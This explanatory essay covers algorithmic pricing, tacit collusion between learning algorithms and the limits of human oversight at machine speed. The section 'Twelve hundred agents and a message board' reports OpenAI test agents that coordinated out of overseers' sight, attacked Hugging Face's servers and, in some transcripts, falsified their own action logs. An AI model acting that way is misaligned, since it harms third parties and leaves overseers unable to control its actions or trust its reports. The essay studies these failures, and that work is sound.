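# Machine-speed coordination between algorithms: how it escapes human notice and why it can settle on exploitative outcomes

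## Prices, learning algorithms and what counts as collusion

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set and change prices. Airlines and hotels have done this for decades, and online marketplaces have since brought the practice to small sellers. According to a count cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices by 2015. Financial firms also use software to handle their buy and sell orders. These programs watch competitors and respond faster than a person could check each move.

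Economists and competition authorities worry that rival firms' pricing programs may settle on prices well above competitive levels without anyone agreeing to it, and perhaps without anyone noticing. People disagree about whether this counts as collusion, and a numerical example of a small market makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

Take two firms that sell similar but not identical goods, such as two brands of running shoe. In each round both post a price at the same moment, buyers choose, and a new round begins. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The usual way to describe the buyers is logit demand, a formula in which a price cut draws customers over gradually and not all at once. Seller 1's share of the buyers is

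D₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the goods, and μ measures how different buyers think the two goods are. The 1 at the end stands for the option to buy nothing. A seller's profit in a round is its share multiplied by its margin, that is, price minus unit cost. In the example a = 2, μ = 0.25 and the unit cost is 1, the values that Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, takes over from Calvano and colleagues.

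The competitive price, or one-shot Nash equilibrium, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. With logit demand, a seller's best margin equals μ divided by the share of buyers it does not serve. When both sellers follow that rule, each charges 1.473 and serves 47.1 per cent of buyers, which gives a margin of 0.25/0.529, or 0.473. Competition does not push the price down to cost in this market because some buyers prefer one brand and will pay a little more for it. The margin vanishes only as μ shrinks towards zero and the goods become perfect substitutes.

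The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. At that price, the margin equals μ divided by the share of buyers who buy nothing, which gives a price of 1.925. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that without the option to buy nothing, total demand would never shrink and the joint-profit price would be infinite.

| Situation | Price, seller 1 | Price, seller 2 | Profit, seller 1 | Profit, seller 2 | Buyers who buy nothing |
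|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 | 0.2229 | 6% |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | 27% |
| Seller 1 undercuts the monopoly price | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.4117 | 0.2008 | 16% |

Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive. To compare markets, researchers use a collusion index, which Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, define as

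(average profit per seller − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers earn the full monopoly profit. It is based on profits, which do not rise in proportion to prices. Banerjee's learning programs ended at an average price of 1.646, which is 38 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charged 1.646 in every round would have an index of about 0.57, because profit climbs steeply at first and flattens out near the monopoly price. The index also measures an outcome rather than conduct. It is still 0.73 in the last row of the table, where one seller has just taken a large part of the other's customers.

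### Why sellers undercut, and what can stop them

Suppose both sellers charge 1.925. If seller 1 cuts its price to 1.662, the most profitable choice for that round, its margin shrinks, but its share of buyers rises from 36 to 62 per cent and its profit rises by 22 per cent. Seller 2 loses two fifths of its profit. Its best response is to cut its own price to about 1.55, which would bring its profit back up to roughly 0.30. If the sellers keep responding this way, their prices fall towards 1.473, where neither can gain by cutting further.

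That reasoning holds if the sellers compete for only one round. Over repeated rounds, seller 1 must weigh today's gain against what seller 2 will do tomorrow. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit earned a round later. Suppose each seller charges 1.925 as long as the other does, and switches permanently to the competitive price after any cut, a strategy known as the grim trigger. A cut then raises the seller's profit by 0.074 once and lowers it by 0.115 in every later round, so it is unprofitable if δ is at least 0.39. A punishment of one round at the competitive price, followed by a return to 1.925, is also enough to deter a cut if δ is at least 0.65.

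The second sort of strategy, which answers a price cut with lower prices for a while and then raises them again, is a reward-punishment scheme. Such schemes make high prices possible but not certain. Two sellers who charge 1.473 in every round are also in equilibrium, as are sellers who hold many of the prices between 1.473 and the high ones. With so many equilibria, both sellers somehow have to arrive at the same one.

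Firms can solve that problem by talking. In explicit collusion they communicate about a joint strategy, and in most countries competition law targets the agreement rather than the high price. In tacit collusion they don't communicate, but each seller keeps its price high because of how it expects the others to react. People are rather bad at this. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2018), the working-paper version of the 2020 article, summarises laboratory evidence that two human sellers who cannot communicate sometimes get slightly above the competitive price, three usually end up close to it, and four or more tend to price even lower. Software might not share this weakness, which is one reason to care about it.

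A seller that answers a price cut with its own cut may not be punishing its rival. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, a critical review of the field, distinguishes replies that cost the punisher money from replies that do not. Seller 2's move to 1.55 is its most profitable answer. The move discourages undercutting a little, but it is poor evidence of collusion because any competitive firm would make it. A drop to 1.30 would earn seller 2 about 0.23 when it could have earned 0.30, and that sacrifice makes sense only as a way to deter the next cut.

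### Three kinds of pricing software

The oldest pricing programs follow fixed rules. A programmer specifies that the price should match the cheapest rival, or rise when stock runs low, and so controls the strategy. Such rules can still produce senseless prices. In a 2017 speech, Margrethe Vestager, then European Commissioner for Competition, described two sellers of a textbook. One seller's program matched the rival's price, while the other's always set a price 27 per cent higher. The price reached 23 million dollars before anyone noticed. Fixed rules can also carry out a collusive strategy, but only if somebody has devised it and written it into the program.

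Reinforcement learners receive a goal, usually profit, and find their own strategy by trial and error. The research literature leans heavily on one of them, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In a pricing game the action is a price p. The situation, or state s, is typically the pair of prices from the previous round. The program stores its estimates in a table, with one cell Q(s, p) for every combination. After each round it updates a single cell:

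new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, p) + α · [ π + δ · max Q(s′, p′) ]

On the right, π is the profit the seller has just earned, and s′ is the market's new state. The expression max Q(s′, p′) is the highest value in the table for that state, over all prices p′ the seller could charge next. The discount factor δ is the same as before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets relative to the old estimate.

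Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and both sellers have been charging 1.925. In seller 1's table, an undercut has an estimated value of 6.75, the same as earning the monopoly profit forever. Seller 1 cuts its price to 1.662 and earns 0.4117, but the market moves to a state whose best cell holds only 4.46, the value of permanent competition. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.75 + 0.15 × (0.4117 + 0.95 × 4.46), or about 6.43. Although the cut was profitable in that round, its estimated value fell. The table can thus come to reflect later consequences, even though nobody programmed any notion of retaliation.

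The program cannot learn the value of prices it never charges, so it must explore by sometimes charging a price other than the one it currently rates best. The common method picks a price at random with probability ε and the best-rated price otherwise. Calvano and colleagues let ε fall over time as e^(−βt), where t counts the rounds and β sets the speed of the decline. With β = 0.000004, a value they study closely, the program still picks at random in two rounds out of three after 100,000 rounds, and in about one out of fifty after a million. It needs this many rounds because, with 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, its table has 3,375 cells, and each must be visited many times.

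Q-learning provably finds the best strategy for a single decision-maker in a stable environment, given suitable exploration. It has no such guarantee when a rival is also learning, because the environment then shifts with every change in the rival's table. The program treats the rival's price as one more feature of the state and has no representation of the rival itself.

It is doubtful how closely real pricing software resembles this. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), an overview of the field, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widely used in practice. Banerjee notes that one product used at German petrol stations relies on deep learning, in which a neural network replaces the table and can generalise from one situation to similar ones. Results from Q-learning are best read as results about one simple, transparent method in a large family of learning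 algorithms.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) give each seller a large language model instructed in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. After every round the model receives all prices and its own sales, but not the demand formula. Unlike a Q-learning agent, it has no table of values to fill. It also needs no long training period in the market, because it has already been trained on a vast body of text, and this removes one of the main practical objections to Q-learning. But its strategy is much harder to inspect, since there is no table to read and the wording of the instructions becomes part of the design. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

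### What a high price proves

An exploitative outcome is a stable pattern of play in which algorithms gain at the expense of buyers or other traders, compared with the competitive benchmark. Two programs that keep their prices at 1.925 round after round fit this definition, however they reached that price. Buyers pay 0.45 more than under competition, and about a fifth of them stop buying.

The programs may have reached high prices by mistake. Conjeaud and colleagues point to sellers whose software estimates demand as though they had no competitor, which is known to be able to push prices above the competitive level. A program with no memory of past prices can also get stuck at a high price. Neither it nor an identical competitor can punish the other for undercutting, but both keep the price high because they haven't found that 1.662 would earn more. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari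 and colleagues, 2023) calls this spurious collusion and reserves "genuine" for high prices that rest on a reward-punishment scheme. It attributes the difference largely to how, and how much, the programs explore.

Other researchers define algorithmic collusion by its result. Fish and colleagues adopt a broad definition by Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, under which it is any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. This definition covers everything that hurts buyers, but it puts two different mechanisms under one name. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) repeats the warning against conflating supracompetitive pricing with collusion. It seems better to keep "exploitative outcome" for the result and "tacit collusion" for one of its causes.

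Outside a simulation, even the result is hard to establish. A price of 1.473 and a cost of 1 give a markup of 47 per cent, but in this market ordinary competition produces that markup. An investigator needs to know demand as well as cost to show that a price is supracompetitive. Showing that it is collusive requires knowing what would happen after a price cut, and no firm makes one while prices stay high and steady.

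Calvano and colleagues argued in 2018 that how worrying high prices are depends on their cause. If they come from poor learning, the problem should fade as the software improves, but if programs have correctly learned that undercutting brings retaliation, better software will probably make it worse. The first prediction may be too optimistic, because a firm replaces a pricing program when it notices lost profit. Two firms that earn 0.3375 a round, half as much again as under competition, have little reason to look for a profit of 0.4117 that neither has seen.

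## Why people cannot follow coordination at machine speed

The speed of trading or pricing software can keep the people who oversee it from noticing a problem in time, from stepping in before the damage is done, or from reconstructing afterwards what the programs did and why. Any of these can happen without the others. A market crash that thousands of traders watch can still take months to explain. Two shops' programs can keep prices high for a year without anyone noticing, even though every price is public and the authorities have plenty of time to act.

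### From milliseconds to months

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson and colleagues looked for jumps in stock prices that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, a limit they chose to be faster than typical human reactions. Nobody can step in during such an event. Most of the harm that worries regulators takes longer, and the time a person needs to work out what is happening then matters more than how fast they can react.

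The trading firm Knight Capital lost 460 million dollars in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, after a technician forgot to copy a piece of code to one of its servers. As Chiodo and Müller (2025) recount in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, the software stopped recording completed orders as complete and kept sending them again. People can react within 45 minutes, but finding the fault in that time is harder.

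Online repricing can be far slower. The two programs behind the 23-million-dollar textbook took a day to complete a cycle, according to Chiodo and Müller, and each cycle raised the price by 26.6 per cent. At that rate, the price of a 100-dollar book would pass 23 million dollars in seven to eight weeks.

Official investigators work on a scale of weeks to months. After US share prices collapsed and recovered on 6 May 2010, staff at two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out on 18 May. The final findings followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

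| Event | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in a stock's price, in what Johnson and colleagues call the all-machine phase | under 0.65 seconds | *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* |
| Upward spikes in the same phase | under 0.95 seconds | *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* |
| Fall and rebound of US share indices, 6 May 2010 | 36 minutes | Chiodo and Müller |
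| Knight Capital's runaway orders | 45 minutes | Chiodo and Müller |
| One cycle of repricing by the two booksellers | 1 day | Chiodo and Müller |
| Preliminary official report on 6 May 2010 | 12 days | CFTC and SEC |
| Final official report on 6 May 2010 | 147 days | CFTC |

The final explanation of the 2010 crash thus took almost 6,000 times as long as the crash.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

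The 2010 Flash Crash started in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of US shares. The sequence below (in Eastern time) comes from the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017).

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers were growing scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Whenever other traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster even if no new buyer had appeared.

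The first buyers were intermediaries, investors who wanted to own the contracts, and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling the corresponding shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The intermediaries included high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells very rapidly and holds positions only briefly. They had little capacity to hold contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on that day or the three before it, whereas the fund's program had sold about 35,000 by 2:45.

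At 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, then halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but none were executed. At 2:45:33 the market reopened and the price steadied. It gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to testimony by CME Group, the exchange's owner.

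Individual shares and funds kept falling for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels, and many of these were small investors' orders. By 3:08 most prices had returned to roughly their earlier levels.

People noticed the fall, and the two regulators put out a joint statement the same day. Intervening was harder. Only thirteen minutes passed between the start of the sale and the halt, and a form of automatic circuit breaker, rather than a person, stopped the fall in the E-mini. Explaining the fall was hardest, and people still disagree about parts of the explanation. The official timeline begins with the fund's sale, while Chiodo and Müller also blame a trader who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel. The data company Nanex has argued that the fund's program never sent orders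 that would trade at once, but Kirilenko and colleagues note that two other researchers found that half of its orders were of this kind.

High-frequency traders were the obvious suspects, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change while prices fell, whereas that of slower market makers did. The high-frequency traders' usual pattern still did harm. On the three days before the crash, if they were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following twenty. This fits a theory in which fast traders accept offers that slower ones have not yet updated. In a 2014 version of the study, the researchers conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it, at a cost to all slower traders.

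The flash crash is good evidence about the limits of oversight but hardly any about collusion, because the programs did not collude, tacitly or explicitly. Each followed its own rule, and the rules worked badly together. Nothing in the record suggests that any program passed up a profitable trade to avoid retaliation by the others, and no stable pattern emerged that let one group keep profiting.

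### Crashes too short to see

The flash crash lasted long enough for people to watch it, but Johnson and colleagues argue that many smaller crashes end before anyone could. They counted a crash when a stock's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. They also looked for upward spikes. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, a dozen or more per trading day. From the durations, they inferred an abrupt change in the market from a phase in which people and machines traded together to one in which only machines took part. In a 2013 paper, which Chiodo and Müller quote, they describe an ecology with crowds of predatory algorithms.

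The dispute is mainly about what causes these events. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Heckens and Guhr (2025) call the mechanisms controversial and study the role of single large market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available. They extend earlier work on 2007 and 2008 to data from 2014 and 2021. Such an order is a rival explanation because it can use up the waiting offers at ten successive prices within milliseconds without any program responding to another, and a person could have sent it. A duration of 650 milliseconds is too short for a human to have reacted during the event, but it does not show that machines were reacting to each other, let alone coordinating.

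Such short timescales severely limit what staff can do to steady a market, as Heckens and Guhr also hold. But Johnson and colleagues were able to detect all 18,520 events later, in records of stock prices.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

Programs can also coordinate outside a market. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were language models that could work through long tasks on a computer without supervision at each step. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. Many received tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some of those agents found a place where they could leave messages for one another.

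Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents' behaviour counts as coordination. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, around a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work. Agents used signals such as HOLD and STOP to avoid disrupting each other, though not always successfully. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others soon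 dropped what they were doing to join in. METR found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it independently and disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. Each company held only part of the evidence. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

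Speed alone does not explain those nine days, because people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, but the information had not reached those who could have acted on it. The first message on an improvised board dates from 12 May, and one internal team observed such messages later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents using a message board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or what the messages meant.

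### Is such coordination undetectable?

People were able to detect coordination at machine speed in these cases because software leaves records. In each case, somebody eventually used them to work out much of what had happened. The obstacles were the volume of the records and the difficulty of getting and interpreting them.

Fast programs produce more records per hour, which adds to the volume people have to review. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that for the preliminary report on the flash crash, the SEC gathered data on over 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities, on each exchange, for every millisecond of the day. The exchange's staff reviewed a period with more than 3 million system messages. In the OpenAI case, METR received 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read.

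Software can help with this, but its analysis may not be trustworthy. Hugging Face used a language model to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and estimates that it did in hours what would usually take days. METR's investigators also used AI agents for analysis during six days at OpenAI, spending about 400,000 dollars' worth of computing credits, and judged that the work would have been infeasible otherwise. But the agents made mistakes, one of which left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as around 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

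Access to records of what algorithms do depends on rules and on companies' goodwill. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow individual accounts because the exchange passes its audit trail to the CFTC, while the public sees prices and quantities but no names. METR saw what OpenAI chose to share. Sellers' pricing software is even harder to observe. Chiodo and Müller point out that no comprehensive register of deployed algorithms exists, so even the firms that run them may not know which other programs they are dealing with. An investigator looking at two shoe sellers might not know that software sets their prices.

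Records can also mislead. METR found that agents had falsified the log of their own actions in around 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but a more skilful falsification would be harder to find. Even an accurate record needs interpreting. A complete price history shows that one seller cut its price and the other followed, but not whether the second cut was a punishment. Economists have developed statistical tests to find out.

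Slow coordination can also go unnoticed. The textbook's price rose in public, once a day, for weeks, and OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for more than two months before the alert of 19 July. Faster human reflexes would not have helped in either case. The same is true of a steady supracompetitive price, which overseers have months to notice.

In pricing, speed hinders oversight in a narrower way, by hiding changes that happen between checks. Suppose one of the shoe sellers cuts its price at ten in the morning, the rival's program responds within a minute, and both prices are back at 1.925 by noon. An official who checks the two prices every evening sees no change and misses the episode that would reveal how the sellers keep their prices up. Time-stamped records of every price change would include it.

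## How speed changes the reward for undercutting a rival

A shoe seller gains almost nothing from a price cut if a rival matches it within a minute. Fast software therefore affects whether a seller would try a cut. The effect depends on how clearly the sellers see each other's price changes and, most of all, on whether one or both can react quickly.

### Two equally fast sellers

If both shoe sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925, the threat of a permanent return to the competitive price of 1.473 deters undercutting as long as the discount factor δ is at least 0.39. This minimum corresponds to a maximum reaction lag, because a unit of profit that arrives after a lag of L years is worth δ = e^(−rL) today, where r is the annual interest rate.

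A cut therefore does not pay if

e^(−rL) ≥ 0.39

which means that L must be no more than about 0.93/r. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the rival can take almost 19 years to react and the cut is still unprofitable. Even at 50 per cent it can take almost two.

Sellers don't need software for this. A clerk who checks the rival's prices once a week already brings δ to 0.999, and a program that reacts in milliseconds can only move it slightly closer to 1. If interest rates were all that mattered, speed would make almost no difference to collusion between sellers who can see each other's prices.

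### What a shorter lag adds

Real sellers have other reasons to take a quick profit. A firm may be short of cash, its sales manager may be about to leave, or it may doubt that the rival is paying attention. The reward for undercutting then depends on how much the firm gains before the rival reacts. Suppose one unit of price is 100 dollars, so that the shoes cost 192.50 dollars at the monopoly price, and 100 shoppers a day come to the market. Each seller earns about 3,375 dollars a day at that price, and undercutting brings in an extra 742 dollars a day. The total gain is about 5,200 dollars if the rival takes a week to react, 31 dollars if it takes an hour, and about 50 cents if it takes a minute.

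Suppose a manager's bonus depends only on profit up to the end of the quarter. If a rival needs a week to react, undercutting it increases the bonus at any time in the last eleven days or so. If the rival needs an hour, undercutting increases the bonus only in the last hour and forty minutes. This example supports the more plausible version of an argument by the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke, which Dorner reports, that instant punishment could make collusion workable in markets where it used to be infeasible.

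Faster reactions also make punishment cheaper. To wipe out the gain from a cut, sellers must charge the competitive price for about 65 per cent as long as they took to react, which is four and a half days if they react in a week and 39 minutes if they react in an hour. Sellers will start some price wars by mistake, for instance when a program misreads a rival's clearance sale as an attempt to undercut it. Each mistake costs each seller about 5,200 dollars if they react in a week but only 31 dollars if they react in an hour, so fast sellers can afford to punish on weak evidence.

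Speed can help sellers reach a high price in the first place. Suppose both charge 1.473 and one wants both to charge 1.925. If it raises its price first, it loses about 1,050 dollars of profit a day while it is alone at 1.925, but a fifteen-minute trial costs it only 11 dollars. If the rival follows, the extra profit recovers that loss in another fifteen minutes. If the rival doesn't, the first seller can lower its price again before many buyers have noticed.

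The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) described something similar in August 2014, when it brought a case against five petrol retailers and a data company, Informed Sources. The retailers exchanged prices for all their stations every 15 or 30 minutes on the company's platform, which drivers could not access. The ACCC alleged that a retailer could propose a price increase there, watch the response and quickly withdraw the proposal if too few rivals followed. *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) analyses the platform as a channel for such signals. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* summarises research on seven years of Melbourne prices that links coordination through the platform to a rise of about 30 per cent in profit margins. The ACCC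 settled the case in December 2015, so the allegation never led to a judgment.

### From possible to inevitable

The effects of speed described so far make high prices easier to reach and keep, but two sellers who both charge 1.473 could still do so forever. In the 2015 working paper *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Bruno Salcedo argued that algorithms can rule this out. In his model, each seller commits to an algorithm, its rival can find out what that algorithm does, and each seller occasionally gets a chance to replace its own. If those chances are rare enough, the sellers' joint profit ends up close to the monopoly level in every equilibrium.

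*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) shows the reasoning in a version with only two prices, here 1.473 and 1.925. Suppose seller 1's program always charges 1.473. Seller 2 discovers this by trying a few prices, which costs little because programs respond so fast. Seller 2 then does better with a program that matches whatever seller 1 charges than with a copy of seller 1's program. At first both charge 1.473 and earn 0.2229 each. When seller 1 next revises its program, its best choice is to match as well and start at 1.925, because seller 2 will match any price. Both then earn 0.3375, and neither has a reason to return to 1.473.

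The argument works because a program stays in place while the rival responds to it. In an ordinary repeated game, seller 2 could not credibly promise to match a higher price later, since it would be free to undercut when the time came. Lamba and Zhuk prove that the monopoly price is the only lasting outcome of the two-price game if a seller gains less by undercutting than its rival loses by being undercut. The logit example meets this condition easily. A seller that charges 1.473 while its rival charges 1.925 earns 0.030 more than the monopoly profit, and the rival earns 0.105 less than the competitive profit.

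Lamba and Zhuk accept the mechanism but object to the limiting case in which Salcedo proved his result. The result depends on how heavily sellers discount profits between one revision and the next, which Lamba and Zhuk measure by β = m/(r + m), where r is the interest rate and m is the number of chances per year to revise the algorithm. Salcedo's result holds as β approaches zero. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, even a β of 0.5 means that a seller can revise its algorithm only once in 20 years. Five chances a year, which they consider more realistic, give a β of 0.99. When sellers can revise this often, collusion is no longer inevitable. In Lamba and Zhuk's numerical example, permanent competition is again a possible equilibrium at a β of 0.85.

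Lamba and Zhuk recover much of the result by restricting attention to Markov perfect equilibria, in which a seller's choice of algorithm depends only on the rival's current algorithm and not on the history of the market. With this restriction and any number of possible prices, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. They defend the restriction by showing how strange the strategies behind a competitive equilibrium can be. In their example, a seller that switches to matching sets off an irregular sequence of responses, including thirteen competitive algorithms in a row. But that sequence is only a threat. As long as neither seller switches, both follow the very simple policy of always charging the competitive price.

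The assumption that sellers can read each other's programs may be an even weaker point. Lamba and Zhuk's programs respond only to the rival's current price, so if there are 15 possible prices, a seller can work out the rival's whole program in 15 trials. A program that also used past prices would take far longer to decipher, and Lamba and Zhuk acknowledge that the cost of experimenting could then become substantial. Dorner points out that research on algorithmic collusion often treats understanding another algorithm as trivial. It can be hard, especially if each program's behaviour depends on its predictions about the other. Salcedo and his critics have shown that quick reactions and temporary commitment can push sellers away from low prices, but not that real sellers with complicated software must end up with high ones.

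### When faster reactions undermine collusion

All of this assumes that each seller sees the other's prices exactly. If sellers have to guess, speed can work against them.

Suppose the shoe sellers give private discounts, so each can judge the other only by its own sales. A secret price cut by one lowers the other's daily sales by one standard deviation, about as much as they typically vary by chance. If a seller's sales on any day fall below a set level, it starts a ten-day price war. The sellers choose that level so that a secret cut is just barely unprofitable. With the profits in the example, bad luck alone then starts a price war about once every five months, which the sellers can tolerate.

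If the sellers react every hour instead, a secret cut that lasts an hour earns only 31 dollars. But it is also much harder to detect, because it lowers the hour's sales by only a fifth of a standard deviation, and there are 24 times as many occasions for a false alarm. To deter such cuts, the sellers need a trigger so sensitive that chance drops in sales set it off about every 13 days. If they react every minute, they get a false alarm every day and a half and spend most of their time in price wars. Even these figures make collusion look easier to sustain than it is, because sellers who are often in price wars have less to lose from another one.

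If the sellers waited and judged a whole day's sales at once, a seller that knew by noon that the day was going well could cheat safely in the afternoon.

In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce separate how quickly people can act from how quickly they receive information. When everyone sees everything, shorter periods help cooperation in the same way as a lower interest rate. When information is noisy, the effect of shorter periods depends on the kind of news people receive. Cooperation can survive very fast moves if cheating tends to cause sudden bad events that everyone recognises, but it breaks down if the only news is an occasional good event, because the absence of one is weak evidence that somebody cheated. Releasing information late and in batches can help, because the participants can't adjust their behaviour in the meantime. In *Impossibility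 of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), Sannikov and Skrzypacz model two firms that sell identical goods, choose how much to produce and see only a market price that fluctuates continuously and at random. As the firms' reaction time shrinks towards zero, the scope for collusion disappears.

These results carry over poorly to goods with posted prices. A repricing program reads the price itself from the rival's web page, so there is no noise to misinterpret. The results apply better where the price a customer actually pays is hidden, as with personal coupons or negotiated contracts. Whether speed helps collusion therefore depends on which prices the software can read, and a seller might do more for competition by hiding its discounts than by repricing more slowly.

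### One fast seller and one slow one

When only one seller is fast, prices can rise even if the slow seller doesn't care about the future. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, divide time into periods. The slow seller sets a price at the start of each period and cannot change it until the next. The fast seller's algorithm also sets a price at the start, but it can respond to the slow seller's price partway through. The speed advantage, α, is the fraction of the period that remains after the algorithm responds. If one firm can change its price every 15 minutes and the other every hour, α is 0.75.

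The fast seller picks a target price for each of them. Its algorithm keeps to its own target as long as the slow seller does too, and otherwise switches to the most profitable reply. The slow seller goes along if, for every other price p it might charge,

profit at the targets ≥ (1 − α) · profit from p before the reply + α · profit from p after the reply

Suppose both sellers target a price of 1.925. If the slow seller cuts its price to 1.662, it earns 0.412 until the algorithm responds. The algorithm's most profitable reply is about 1.555, which reduces the slow seller's profit to 0.237. Keeping its price at 1.925 would earn the slow seller 0.3375, so the cut is less profitable once α exceeds 0.0742/0.1747, or about 0.425. Cutting to a slightly different price does not noticeably change this threshold.

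If the slow seller reprices once a week, the algorithm has about four days to respond, so it only needs to be faster than its rival. Its threat is also credible, because the threatened reply is the fast seller's most profitable one. This kind of pressure can therefore exist even when no seller gives up profit to punish a rival.

The fast seller could gain by cheating. With the slow seller stuck at 1.925, the fast seller could drop its own price to 1.662 and earn 0.412. A slow seller that expected this would not charge 1.925 in the first place. Brown and MacKay argue that commitment prevents this cheating, because the firm rewrites its algorithm only occasionally and the algorithm follows its rule in between. They illustrate how much the two features matter with a simpler market that has linear demand and zero costs.

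| Fast seller has | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Full commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Instant reactions only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| For comparison: collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Commitment or speed alone raises prices by at most 14 per cent. Together they roughly double prices, and nearly all the extra profit goes to the fast seller.

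The slow seller's price ends up above the collusive one. Colluding sellers would avoid this because it lowers their joint profit, but the fast seller maximizes only its own profit. It pushes the rival's price up so that buyers switch to the fast seller's brand, and stops just before the rival would prefer to break away.

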